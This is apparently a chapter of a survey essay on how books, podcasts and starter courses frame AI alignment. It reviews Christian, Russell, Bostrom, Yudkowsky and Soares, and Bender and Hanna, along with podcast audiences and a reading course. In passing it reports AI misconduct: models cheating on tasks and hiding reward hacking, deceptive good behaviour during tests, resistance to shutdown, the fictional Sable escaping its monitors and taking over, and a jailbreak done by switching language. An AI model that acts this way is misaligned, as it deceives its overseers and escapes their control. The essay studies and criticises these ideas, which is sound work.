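Christian began full-time work on his book in 2016. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, in *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), he recalled that two earlier books had raised alarms, *Superintelligence* about long-term existential risk and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* about the ethics of machine learning. He wanted to write about the people who were responding. He suspected that technical safety research and research on fairness, accountability and transparency were "really part of the same project". About half the people he talked to agreed and half disagreed.

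In *The Alignment Problem*, a review for forensic psychiatrists, Grabb (2024) quotes Christian's definition of the problem as how to ensure that AI models capture our norms and values, understand what we mean and, "above all, do what we want". This definition conflates several of the targets that Gabriel separated.

The first part of the book, "Prophecy", is mostly about systems that make predictions. The chapter on representation covers photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, face recognition that works badly for minorities, and language models that pick up stereotypes. Christian explains one repair in detail. A model can represent each word as a vector, or list of numbers, so that words with related meanings have similar vectors. Researchers find a direction *g*, of length one, that runs roughly from "he" to "she". They then remove the part of a word's vector *w* that lies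 along it:

*w*′ = *w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*.

The fix Christian describes for gender bias in a word model should leave "nurse" no closer to "she" than to "he". A blogger who worries about AI catastrophe thought Christian gave enough detail to implement most of it (Bayesian Investor, *The Alignment Problem*, 2021). But the repaired model treated "grandmothered in" as just as appropriate as "grandfathered in", and whether "rabbi" should lose its association with men depends on whether the congregation is Orthodox or Reform.

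The fairness chapter begins with a 1927 attempt in Illinois to predict parole violations and moves on to COMPAS, a risk score that journalists at ProPublica accused of racial bias in 2016. It ends with the conflict between standards of fairness, which no score can avoid when groups reoffend at different rates.

The chapter on transparency has one of the book's best stories, which a long summary on the Alignment Forum, *The Alignment Problem*, retells. Rich Caruana had trained a neural network to estimate how likely pneumonia patients were to die. A colleague trained a simpler model on the same data, and it produced a readable rule that patients with asthma were low-risk and could go home. The pattern was real, because doctors considered asthma so dangerous that they put these patients straight into intensive care, and fewer of them died as a result. A hospital that followed the rule would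 have withdrawn the care that was keeping them alive. Caruana realised that his network must have learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it there. Twenty years later, he used a more powerful interpretable model and found that it also linked chest pain, heart disease and being over 100 to a lower risk of death.

"Agency", the second part, covers reinforcement learning. The chapter on reinforcement is largely a history of how psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists worked out how an agent can learn from rewards that arrive late. In temporal-difference learning, the agent learns from changes in its own forecasts. Suppose that on Monday it forecasts an 80% chance of rain on Friday, and on Tuesday it lowers the forecast to 60%. It can correct how it made Monday's forecast without waiting for Friday. Dopamine in the brain turned out to track a similar change in expectations.

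The next chapter is about shaping, which means rewarding an agent for partial progress. The psychologist B. F. Skinner wanted to teach a pigeon to bowl, but waiting for it to swipe at the ball didn't work. When he rewarded it just for looking at the ball, and then for anything closer to a swipe, it learned in minutes. But an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination learned to ride in circles instead, because this earned more reward.

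To see why this happens, suppose the agent earns a point for each metre it moves towards the destination and loses nothing for moving away. A lap that goes 10 metres closer and 10 metres back then earns 10 points, and the agent can repeat it forever. If the agent loses a point for each metre away, the lap earns nothing overall, while a straight ride still earns points. More generally, designers can score each position by how good it is and set the bonus for each move to the new score minus the old one. The bonuses then add up to zero over any loop.

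Christian also describes a simulation in which David Ackley and Michael Littman let agents inherit what they found rewarding. Evolution favoured agents that liked trees, because trees hid them from predators. Over their lifetimes, these agents learned to stay among trees so well that they starved without ever leaving. They had already reproduced by then, so the taste for trees survived. Evolution had selected the agents for leaving offspring, but they sought out trees, a mismatch similar to the one the safety community worries about in training.

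The next chapter is about curiosity, which helps when rewards are rare. By 2015 a single system could play 60 Atari games, most of them extremely well, but it could not score a point at Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers tried rewarding agents for finding new things. One such agent stopped partway through a maze at a television screen, because the screen kept showing it new images.

The last part, "Normativity", is about learning goals from people instead of writing them down. It starts with imitation. Nobody can list everything that good driving involves, but a person can demonstrate it to a machine. In the early 1990s a student's system called ALVINN learned this way and drove from Pittsburgh to Lake Erie. But a small error can take the car into a position that the human driver never demonstrated, where the system is likely to make a larger error.

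The chapter on inference covers methods for inferring people's goals. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. In a related method, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. After about an hour, the robot could do a backflip. The final chapter, on uncertainty, covers machines that treat even an explicit score only as evidence of what their designers wanted. Such an agent might have stopped in the CoastRunners lagoon to ask its designers whether scoring points was the goal.

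### Does one idea run through the book?

The chapters are connected by the idea that systems learn a stand-in for what their developers want. This fits the biased word vectors, the asthma rule and the bicycle very well. It fits the fairness chapter less well, partly because people there want incompatible things, so even a perfect stand-in for one group's wishes would fail another's. The chapter on reinforcement is more about how to make an agent competent. The reviewer who summarised *The Alignment Problem* on the Alignment Forum loved the book but similarly thought that the first two parts were partly organised around capabilities, that their connections to alignment "aren't always explicit", and that only the last part addressed the problem directly.

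The book's progress from problem to solution is less straightforward than the order of its chapters suggests, because some of the methods at the end would make the failures at the beginning worse. Amazon's hiring tool learned from the company's past hiring, much as a car might learn to drive by watching a person. Inverse reinforcement learning, applied to the decisions of a prejudiced parole board, might correctly infer that the board wanted to keep one group in prison. Learning from people is therefore both the source of the bias in chapter one and the remedy proposed in chapter seven. The chapters still share more than a word, since both depend on how well human behaviour reveals human values.

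Predicting also differs from acting. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review from Hofstra University, points out that many of the systems in the first three chapters are models that make predictions from data people have supplied. A risk score doesn't take actions and then learn from their effects. Christian has a good answer, which is that companies can switch from one kind of system to the other without users noticing. He told 80,000 Hours that social media companies used to predict whether a person would tap on a given notification. Facebook then moved to reinforcement learning, which also accounts for the chance that the person will get annoyed and turn notifications off six messages later. It used the same network design that DeepMind had used to beat Atari games. "We are the Atari game in that situation," Christian said. This is the best evidence for his hunch, because a technique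 from the agents' half of the book is producing the kind of social effect that ethics researchers study.

The book does not connect biased classifiers to resistance to correction. A court can stop using COMPAS, and COMPAS will not try to prevent it. Christian discusses machines that would let people correct them, but he spends little time on machines that would deceive people to avoid correction. Wiblin and Harris list his lack of worry about explicit deception among the topics of their interview. His one idea therefore explains how a system gets the wrong goal, but not what a capable system might do to keep it, which is most of the subject for MIRI.

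Reviewers took different lessons from Christian's book depending on what they already cared about. Grabb concluded that forensic psychiatrists should learn to detect bias in sentencing and treatment software, and should ask how more independent AI systems will handle suicidal patients. Bayesian Investor had been wary of a book about present-day AI, because most writers with that focus miss the scale of the possible catastrophe, but ended up recommending it to almost anyone as a first book on AI risk. The blogger still found it hard to tell how serious Christian thinks the threat is, because Christian reports that a growing number of researchers fear the end of the world but doesn't say whether he agrees. In *Book Review*, another sceptic from the safety side looked for omissions and was frustrated to find that Christian dealt with them a few pages later.

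Christian's website for *The Alignment Problem* includes praise from O'Neil for his account of the fairness community and from Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to work on catastrophic risk. Publishers choose such quotations, so they are weak evidence, but few books could have received praise from both. The book introduces about a hundred researchers, and a reader could reasonably want to work with any of them.

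The book did lead one person into research, Christian himself. He told Wood (2024), in *Brian Christian*, that writing it had left him with "a sense of unfinished business", and that he had started a doctorate at Oxford. He is studying how to model what people actually value, given that they don't behave like the rational agents in most AI theory. Of the book's nine chapters, the one on inference is closest to this work. He had been writing about computers and human nature for a decade by then, so it is hard to know how much the book changed his direction.

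### Bostrom's and Russell's problem of control

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a machine could be extremely intelligent and have almost any final goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. His famous example is a machine that makes paperclips and eventually turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. He adds that such a machine might cooperate while it was weak and attack once it was sure to win, so good behaviour in tests would prove little. The book contains very little about the failures of existing systems.

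Bostrom divides the remedies into limiting what the machine can do and choosing its goals. Developers could confine it, keep it slow, or install tripwires that shut it down. He doesn't expect these limits to hold forever against a machine much more intelligent than the people confining it, so a great deal depends on deciding what goals it should have and how to build them in. His last chapter describes this as philosophy with a deadline. A student who found the book convincing in 2014 had more reason to study decision theory or ethics than to train neural networks, and MIRI's agenda of the same year would have been a natural next step. But the book is vague about what success would look like. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who formed his early picture of the subject from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, later wrote *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* because he thought the standard "can be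 quite hazy".

Russell makes the problem more specific and offers an engineering solution. He objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. His example of the harm this already does is social media, where an algorithm built to maximise clicks can get more clicks by making users more predictable. He proposes three principles: a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour.

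Russell uses an example about an off switch to show why uncertainty helps. A robot called Robbie is deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner, Harriet. As far as Robbie knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Going ahead is worth +10 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Robbie can also propose the booking and let Harriet switch it off if she objects, which she will do in the 40% of cases where the value is negative. In the other 60% the average value is +30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = +18. Robbie therefore does best by letting Harriet decide whether to switch it off.

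In general, if *U* is the unknown value of the action, asking is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is at least as large as both 0 and the average of *U*. The argument's two obvious weak points are that Harriet has to know what is good for her and Robbie has to remain unsure. Once Robbie is certain that it knows better, it gains nothing by asking.

Someone who wants to work on Russell's agenda needs machine learning, some economics and a good account of why people often act against their own preferences. Russell gives bias little attention in the book, but his critics from outside the safety community mainly complained about other things. David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, reviewed the book in *Nature* and was not convinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. He saw no intelligence in Russell's imaginary robot that suffocates humanity to make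 the oceans less acidic. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in the *New York Times* that a machine could not have general intelligence without common sense and social judgement.

Mitchell was partly right, since current language models do have a fairly good idea of what people mean. But the models that METR caught cheating did so even though they could explain that their users would not have wanted it. A machine can understand human preferences without acting on them, which is why Russell wants to make those preferences its objective.

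### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a halt

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the strictest form of the separate definition, in which the task is to align artificial superintelligence. According to the book, nobody is close to being able to do this. It starts from the fact that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them by hand, so they can't simply write in the values they want. Chapter five argues that a superintelligence with strange values would have no use for a world full of flourishing people. The book then tells a story about an AI called Sable that escapes from its makers and takes over. Chapters ten and eleven argue that existing plans for safe AI will fail. Chapter eleven is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science", and *Resources for Chapter 11*, on the authors' website, covers interpretability among other research.

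In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mainly recommend political action. They want it to be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The largest training runs use tens of thousands. In *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier explains why the details of their argument matter to anyone choosing research. She is also worried about superintelligence, but thinks that "mildly different stories of AI takeover suggest substantively different research and policy agendas". If AI improves gradually, researchers can apply what they learn from weak systems to stronger ones, but if one system suddenly leaps ahead, there may be little to do except prevent that leap.

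Collier's main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a sudden leap in AI capability, which they give only two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his argument doesn't depend on such a leap. In the online discussion *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she repeated the complaint in milder form and admitted that her original wording about a runaway intelligence explosion had been inaccurate. She still thought that the progress of Sable, the AI in the book's fictional scenario, was discontinuous, because it thinks for sixteen hours overnight and by the end more or less has a plan to escape.

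One defender of the book pointed out that Sable's thoughts about escape are not supposed to be new, since according to the book, models were already thinking about how to avoid retraining in 2024. Collier had also written that Sable develops its own internal language, but in the story its developers built it to reason in numbers instead of English. Another participant accepted this correction but thought Collier's point still held, because Sable's way of thinking does change in the story until the monitoring stops working.

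The more important disagreement was about what people can learn from current failures. The book describes how companies trained chatbots to refuse requests for drug recipes in English, and users got round the training by asking in Portuguese. One defender argued that such cases show safeguards keep breaking in ways their designers didn't expect. Collier replied that many other safeguards have worked, and that calling human methods shallow and AI abilities deep just assumes the answer. Research on reward hacking gives some support to both sides. Some models stopped mentioning their cheating after developers penalised them for it, which is the kind of shallow fix Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. But researchers discovered this by experimenting on present-day models, and they now know not to rely on that fix.

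The philosopher William MacAskill objected to what the book would lead people to do. In the forum discussion *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he put the risk of AI takeover between 1% and 40% and recommended pursuing many technical and political measures that each help a little. He feared that readers would neglect these easier measures, or decide that a long international ban was impossible and give up. The MIRI staff member he was answering had thought he was content with the way things were going, but later conceded that this was probably a misreading. MIRI's supporters say critics misstate their view, which is that current safety work is insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill answered that even this view requires great confidence if only a global ban is supposed to make a difference.

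MacAskill also described trying, and failing, to persuade someone who took AI takeover seriously to start giving to AI safety. This person could have doubled the philanthropic money going to the field, but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that this impression came largely from an article Yudkowsky had written for *Time*. This is one anecdote, told by a critic, and the conversation took place before the book came out. Still, it is a rare account of someone deciding what to support based on a definition from popular writing.

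Other sympathetic reviewers wanted a different book. One, in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had hoped for a detailed explanation of how modern AI works and why current safety efforts are likely to fail, but did not find one. Lawfare's reviewer thought the book left three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Most people who work on safety would recognise those as research questions. Yudkowsky and Soares consider them nearly settled, so their readers come away with a cause to join but not much of a research agenda.

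### Books that reject the question

Bender is a linguist and Hanna a sociologist who used to work on Google's ethical AI team. They begin with a 2023 Senate forum where Chuck Schumer asked everyone present, including Russell, for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Bender and Hanna consider such numbers fantasy. They then turn to Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters after face recognition wrongly matched his driving licence to a video of a thief. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when the same kind of mistake put her in custody for eleven hours. The chapter on people who fear AI and people who promote it takes up 26 of the book's 196 pages. Most of the rest is about what companies sell as AI and what it does to workers, patients, artists and people who depend on public services.

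Bender and Hanna object to asking people who care about social justice to "subsume their goals and research under the umbrella of AI safety" (quoted in Hughey, 2025, *'The AI Con' should be required reading on AI fears*). They compare this to colour-blind racism, in which powerful people refuse to talk about race and so leave racist institutions alone. In their view, safety researchers claim to protect everyone, and anyone who joined the safety field to work on racial inequality would constantly have to defend the importance of the subject. Adding a chapter on fairness to alignment research would not satisfy them. From their perspective, Christian's shared project looks like one in which safety researchers, as the larger group, would set the terms.

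Bender and Hanna also reject alignment because they think it presupposes "that AI development is inevitable". The blog post *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review from someone who takes AI risk seriously, replies that a country can plan for bioweapons without thinking them inevitable. *If Anyone Builds It* is a clearer counterexample, since it calls on governments to prevent superintelligence from ever being built with current methods. Bender and Hanna agree with that book that AI development is not inevitable, but disagree with it about whether the danger lies in the machines' abilities or in companies' false claims about them.

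The book's view of what AI can do has dated badly. Bender and Hanna finished it in late 2024 and wrote that what companies were developing as AI did not work for most people. *"The AI Con" Con* points out that AI systems can now produce original mathematical proofs and do a large share of programming. But the book's concern about wrongful arrests doesn't depend on this argument, because police could misuse an accurate system too, and more capable software might make some of the abuses it describes easier. A reader can disagree with the book about AI's abilities and still accept nearly everything it says about surveillance and working conditions.

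According to net.wars' *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna want people to shift their attention from speculative risks to the real problems they already have, and their last chapter teaches readers to ask awkward questions about AI products. This approach is useful to a journalist, a union organiser or a researcher who audits public services, but not to someone who wants to know whether a coding agent will sabotage its tests.

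Some people on the ethics side are less hostile to the subject. Virginia Dignum, a professor who works on responsible AI, reviewed Christian's book favourably in *Nature* in 2021. Her own book, *The AI Paradox*, came out in February 2026. Kirkus Reviews' *The AI Paradox* (2025) quotes her response to the alarm of prominent AI researchers, that we should worry more about "those who develop, own and deploy these systems". Someone can agree with her and still think the systems might become dangerous.

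Another 2026 book, the journalist Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete*, also tries to bring the two sides together. Its website presents "an existing harm or existential threat" as one of the "false binaries" that the book will cut through. Christian linked present and future harms through a shared technical failure, whereas Lovely's subtitle blames an industry and its "Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us", which would lead a convinced reader more naturally to labour organising and regulation than to work on reward functions.

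## How podcasts and video explainers define alignment

Podcast hosts rarely set out one definition of alignment and defend it, as a book author can. They bring on a new guest every week or month, usually someone who has spent years on the research agenda under discussion. Regular listeners therefore get their picture of the field from the hosts' choice of guests and topics, even if nobody ever states that picture explicitly. A video scripted by one person is more like a book chapter, but over several years the presenter's choice of topics has the same effect.

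### Five series and their makers

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is the most open about wanting to influence its audience's work. 80,000 Hours says its guests "analyse the case for and against working on different issues". It is a careers charity whose largest funder has long been Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism. The show used to cover a wide range of topics, but in *Changes to the 80k podcast* (2025) the team expected about 80% of future episodes to be about AI. The hosts mostly present alignment as the problem of keeping control of systems more capable than people, and ask listeners to act on it. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* (2026), Wiblin asked people to fight for a state plan that included emergency shutdown powers. His co-host Luisa Rodriguez urged them to apply for several AI safety jobs before Christmas.

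Daniel Filan started AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, in December 2020 as a doctoral student at CHAI, the Berkeley centre that Stuart Russell founded. Listeners support it through Patreon and Ko-fi. Filan asks researchers why they did a piece of work and how it might reduce the risk of AI "permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future potential". This covers any cause of catastrophe, including people who misuse an obedient system. Filan mostly sends listeners to papers, and his notes for each episode link to the research discussed and to the guest's own pages. He has also worked for MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, according to METR's *Daniel Filan*, and in September 2024 the podcast's feed carried a notice about MATS applications.

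The Future of Life Institute makes its own podcast, mostly interviews about the risks of advanced AI. The institute is funded largely by cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin donated in 2021. It also organises open letters that listeners can sign, such as the 2023 call to pause the largest training runs. Robert Miles works on a much smaller scale. *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) puts his support from the Long-Term Future Fund, another grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, at about $300,000 over three years. His best-known videos present the separate definition in its plainest form, with agents that resist being switched off or learn a goal their developers did not intend. He also started AISafety.info, a website that answers newcomers' questions.

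In *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, Bender and Hanna criticise press releases, news articles and executives' blog posts about AI. They stream the show through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which began in 2021 with grants from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. Hanna is its director of research. They reject alignment as a subject, so they don't offer their own account of it. The notes to one episode call people who lobby for AI safety "grifters". They invite listeners to send in bad examples of AI, read their newsletter and book, and take an interest in workers organising against automation.

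### The same few guests

Filan's first three guests all came from his own research centre, according to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021). That is a natural way to start a podcast, but it meant that a listener in January 2021 heard from only one institution. He has since interviewed law professors, a journalist and researchers from several AI companies. Still, the two big interview shows' guests overlap. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and David Duvenaud have been on both, so a listener who subscribes to the second show for another perspective may hear the same person again. None of the guests on Bender and Hanna's latest twenty episodes has been on AXRP. Those guests include a sports journalist, two organisers of technology workers, the memoirist and short-story writer Carmen Maria Machado, and Keoni Mahelona, who builds language technology for Indigenous communities.

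Several listeners complained about the 80,000 Hours podcast's narrower focus in the discussion under *Changes to the 80k podcast*. One had recommended the show to dozens of people over the years, but to nobody since it switched to AI. Another suggested inviting prominent researchers who doubt that language models will lead to general intelligence, such as Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, arguing that hosts who only talk to people who agree with them forget which of their assumptions others don't share. A member of the team replied that he had independently begun to worry that the show was too narrow and repetitive, but that it was now based on a different theory of how to do good.

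### Twenty episodes from each of three shows

In the counts below, each episode appears under one heading, based on the main subject in its title and description. If there are two subjects, the episode appears under the first. The heading doesn't depend on the speakers' attitude, so an episode that mocks predictions of superintelligence appears under the same heading as one that defends them.

| Main subject | AXRP | 80,000 Hours | Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 |
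|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods, interpretability and how AI agents reason | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Advanced AI and society: forecasts, misuse, law, power, AI consciousness | 9 | 17 | 3 |
| Present uses and harms: work, health, schools, war, data centres, the AI business | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Not about AI | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The AXRP episodes run from November 2024 to August 2026, and Bender and Hanna's run from December 2025 to November 2026, excluding a compilation of old clips. The 80,000 Hours sample covers two separate periods, with eleven episodes and videos from autumn 2026 and the nine new full-length interviews from January to March. Some classifications are debatable. Christiano's lectures and an interview with Cotra about using AI to make AI safe could move to the first row, which would raise that row's count for 80,000 Hours to three.

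Even so, 80,000 Hours and AXRP give quite different impressions of the field. Someone who listened only to 80,000 Hours in the autumn would have heard about Congress, China, chip smuggling and how to verify a treaty, and would probably conclude that the main job is to slow AI down. AXRP's listeners hear a good deal about how to study neural networks. Both shows also cover dangers that don't involve AI disobeying people. Filan interviewed Tom Davidson about coups, where the danger is an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants, and Guive Assadi about giving AI systems property rights. But neither sample has an episode mainly about bias or any other present harm. According to 80,000 Hours, Wiblin discussed Meta's leaked estimate that about 10% of its revenue came from advertisements for scams and banned goods as evidence about whether AI companies would regulate themselves.

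The starting point also depends on when someone begins listening. At least four of AXRP's first fifteen numbered episodes were about agent foundations, including two with Vanessa Kosoy on her mathematical theory of how an agent can learn about a world it cannot fully model. Only one of the latest twenty clearly is, an interview with Caspar Oesterheld about how programs should play games against each other when each can read the other's source code. The podcast has followed the field's shift towards experiments on language models.

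Bender and Hanna's only episode on alignment methods is a live recording about Anthropic's long document on how its model Claude should think and behave. Anthropic regards training on such documents as alignment work, but Bender and Hanna ridicule the claim that it gives a chatbot a moral education.

The shows also disagree about what counts as evidence. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Bender and Hanna put "cyber incident" in quotation marks and devoted an episode to the claims that Sam Altman and the press were building on it. In lectures that Wiblin's team released that autumn, Christiano said the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, except that the models did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Depending on the show, a newcomer could come away thinking that the problem is corporate publicity or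 rogue agents.

### How one example narrows the problem

In February 2026, 80,000 Hours released an interview with Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI. His central example is birth control. Evolution led people to reproduce partly by making sex pleasurable. For most of human history sex usually led to children, but contraception separated the two. People who use it may understand that evolution favoured reproduction, but they don't care. Harms thinks AI training leaves models with the same kind of mismatch, and that a model would act on it once powerful enough.

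The evolution example is a good answer to anyone who assumes that an intelligent machine would respect its makers' wishes once it understood them. But it only applies to agents with their own goals and enough power to pursue them in new ways, so it doesn't cover a court's risk score. It also doesn't raise Gabriel's question of whose values a system should follow, because evolution has no intentions. The comparison is weakest in that developers, unlike evolution, can examine a model, test it on cases they choose and train it again.

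From there, Harms proposes training a model only to be corrigible, which means that it defers to its operators and lets them change it or switch it off. Most people in AI want to give these systems good values, but Harms wants to give them none. According to the account that 80,000 Hours published, he argues that any preference about how the world should be, even a kind one, gives a system a motive to resist shutdown. Developers could, for instance, reward the model for giving up power. Harms says nobody has built a benchmark for this or tried it in a training run, and he asked interested listeners to get in touch. The interview covers objections, including that a perfectly obedient machine would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but a newcomer who starts with the birth control example could still have a research project and an email address to contact within three hours.

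On the same podcast a month earlier, Duvenaud, who used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested models for misalignment, argued that people could lose control even if every AI system does exactly what it is told. He thinks Western governments have treated citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them to work and fight. If machines do both more cheaply, citizens lose their leverage, and countries that keep expensive rights may fall behind those that don't. Duvenaud defines alignment narrowly and argues that solving it would not be enough, so a listener who agrees with him has more reason to study political economy than corrigibility.

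Retelling can change an example too. In early 2026, the 80,000 Hours video channel AI in Context adapted Yudkowsky and Soares's story of Sable, an AI that escapes and takes over, as part of a 40-minute film. In the book, Sable reasons in raw numbers and works as a single mind across a huge number of chips, while in the film it reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. 80,000 Hours said it made such changes for simplicity and to resemble current models more closely. The film therefore drops one of the features that Collier and the book's defenders had argued about. Its viewers see a danger that is much closer to existing language models and so easier to start studying.

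### Audiences and what they cost

The shows' audiences differ widely in size. In late 2025 the 80,000 Hours Podcast had about 127,000 subscribers across Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts. On Castbox, a much smaller app, 80,000 Hours had 6,176 subscribers and 303,466 plays in 2026, while Filan's *AXRP* had 82 subscribers and 1,733 plays. Video can reach a much larger audience. One AI in Context film, about a forecast called AI 2027, had 8.9 million views by the end of 2025.

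Abramovitch and Chen tried to work out what donors get for their money. They start with the total minutes that people spend watching a channel, then multiply by three weights:

quality-adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × *Q*ₐ × *Q*_f × *Q*_m.

*Q*ₐ is how valuable the audience is compared with a random person, *Q*_f is how well the video gets an important message across, and *Q*_m is how close that message is to the one the donor would choose. Abramovitch and Chen divided the quality-adjusted minutes by cost and found that good AI safety channels got 150 to 300 per dollar. Paying people the average world wage to watch would buy about 10 ordinary minutes per dollar.

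The scores depend heavily on the weights. Miles's videos had an estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes for about $1 million, or roughly 32 minutes per dollar. His *Q*_f is 1 because his videos are the standard of comparison. Abramovitch gave his audience a weight of 12, which raises the score to about 380 before any discount for *Q*_m. With the weight of 4 given to the audience of Rational Animations, an animated channel, Miles would score about 126. Abramovitch chose the higher weight after asking around 50 people about their favourite AI safety creators. All of them mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of his videos. But these people already knew about AI safety, so they didn't include viewers who watched a video and forgot about it.

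A creator of short videos also disputed the raw numbers. He recalculated his own score as 389 instead of 18, partly because he left out weeks of unpaid work that Abramovitch insisted on counting. He also pointed out that the 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute Podcast belonged to the institute's whole channel. About 12 million came from three films about nuclear war and "slaughterbots", small drones that choose whom to kill, and the podcast itself had closer to 1 million. He added that people stayed for only 12% of his most popular podcasts on average, not the 33% the estimate had assumed, and that some shows buy views through advertising. Abramovitch accepted that the institute's figures were very uncertain. Such estimates can still attract money. Mox's *The Creator Fellowship* cited a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar when it proposed to pay twenty people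 to make AI safety videos for three months.

### From views to careers

*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to Abramovitch and Chen, argues that viewer-minutes are "the wrong proxy" if the aim is to get people to act. If a film had a million viewers and one in 100,000 went into alignment research because of it, it would produce 10 researchers. A technical podcast with 2,000 listeners would produce 20 if it had the same effect on one in 100. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. 80,000 Hours staff thought it reasonable to guess that an hour of watching is anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth as valuable as an hour of reading on their website.

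A 2023 Open Philanthropy survey gives more direct evidence about careers, because it asked people how they became interested in catastrophic risks. *Changes to the 80k podcast* reports that 45% of those who said 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them cited the podcast as an important part of that influence. This is fairly good evidence that committed people value the show, but it doesn't show how many would have ended up in the same work without it. An interest in catastrophic risk is also compatible with either Harms's agenda or Duvenaud's. One of the show's critics doubted that it could recruit anyone, because people who aren't already interested in AI would "never listen".

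## What starter courses include and leave out

In 2020, people who wanted to learn about alignment usually got advice to either read everything on the Alignment Forum or talk to a researcher. The forum held years of posts in no useful order, and beginners couldn't easily tell important ideas from poorly developed ones. Talking to researchers suited people who weren't afraid to ask basic questions, but it took up a lot of the researchers' time. A starter course gives everyone the same selected readings in the same order, so its designer has to decide how many weeks each research agenda deserves.

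### A course for a Cambridge reading group

The best-known starter course began as a way to help a struggling reading group in Cambridge, where a few people met to discuss technical safety papers. Newcomers kept getting lost and not coming back, while the regulars had to keep explaining the same ideas. Dewi Erwan, an organiser at the local effective altruism group, started work on a course with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student who studied the foundations of the alignment problem. They tested it on a couple of local groups. When the pandemic ruled out a larger course in person, Erwan opened applications online, and 230 people from around the world applied. By late 2021, a single round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. In 2022 the organisers founded BlueDot Impact, which has run the course since.

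Some people already in the field thought the course was unnecessary. They had taught themselves from the original papers and posts, and expected anyone serious to do the same. One of BlueDot's founders later conceded that people willing to do this were likely to become good researchers. But he thought a reading list would save even them time, and that without one they might never come across the most important ideas.

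The same founder openly described curriculum writers as framing the field's problems as they see them and helping others adopt their model of what is going on. He didn't think they needed to wait for a consensus, because anyone who disagreed with a published curriculum could criticise it. This works fairly well for the topics in the curriculum, but newcomers are in a poor position to criticise the absence of a topic they have never heard of.

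### The syllabus from 2021 to 2024

Ngo's 2021 course was called AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system with abilities about as broad as a person's. After an optional week on machine learning, participants spent three weeks on why an AGI might acquire goals its makers did not intend, and how that could lead to catastrophe. The next two weeks covered training AI systems under human supervision. Week six covered interpretability and agent foundations, and week seven covered AI governance. Participants then had several weeks for a project.

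Ngo taught alignment as two problems. Outer alignment means giving a system a reward that matches what people want, which OpenAI failed to do for its boat-racing agent. Inner alignment means getting the system to pursue the goal behind the reward. The CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin had an inner alignment problem. Amazon's hiring tool arguably had an outer alignment problem, but the course was about AGI and didn't spend much time on systems like that.

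In the 2022 version, Ngo asked participants to debate Christiano's definition of alignment, in which an aligned system is trying to do what its operator wants. He asked whether "what the human wants" meant what people say, what they think, or what they would think after more reflection. He also asked how a system could be aligned with a group. These questions are close to Gabriel's, but none of that week's core readings covered them, so a group that ran out of time would have missed them.

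Ngo also moved the course towards experiments. In 2021, participants learned about inner alignment from a theoretical paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A year later, Ngo made that paper optional and assigned the CoinRun experiments instead. Interpretability got its own week, and agent foundations shared week seven with governance and careers advice.

That left about half an hour of reading on agent foundations. Participants read the first part of an essay about agents that are part of the world they reason about. A chess program isn't part of the board and can represent all of it, but a robot can't hold a complete model of a world that includes itself. Participants then chose one of three short pieces, one of which was about how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Ngo warned that researchers disagreed about how relevant such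 work was to systems based on deep learning.

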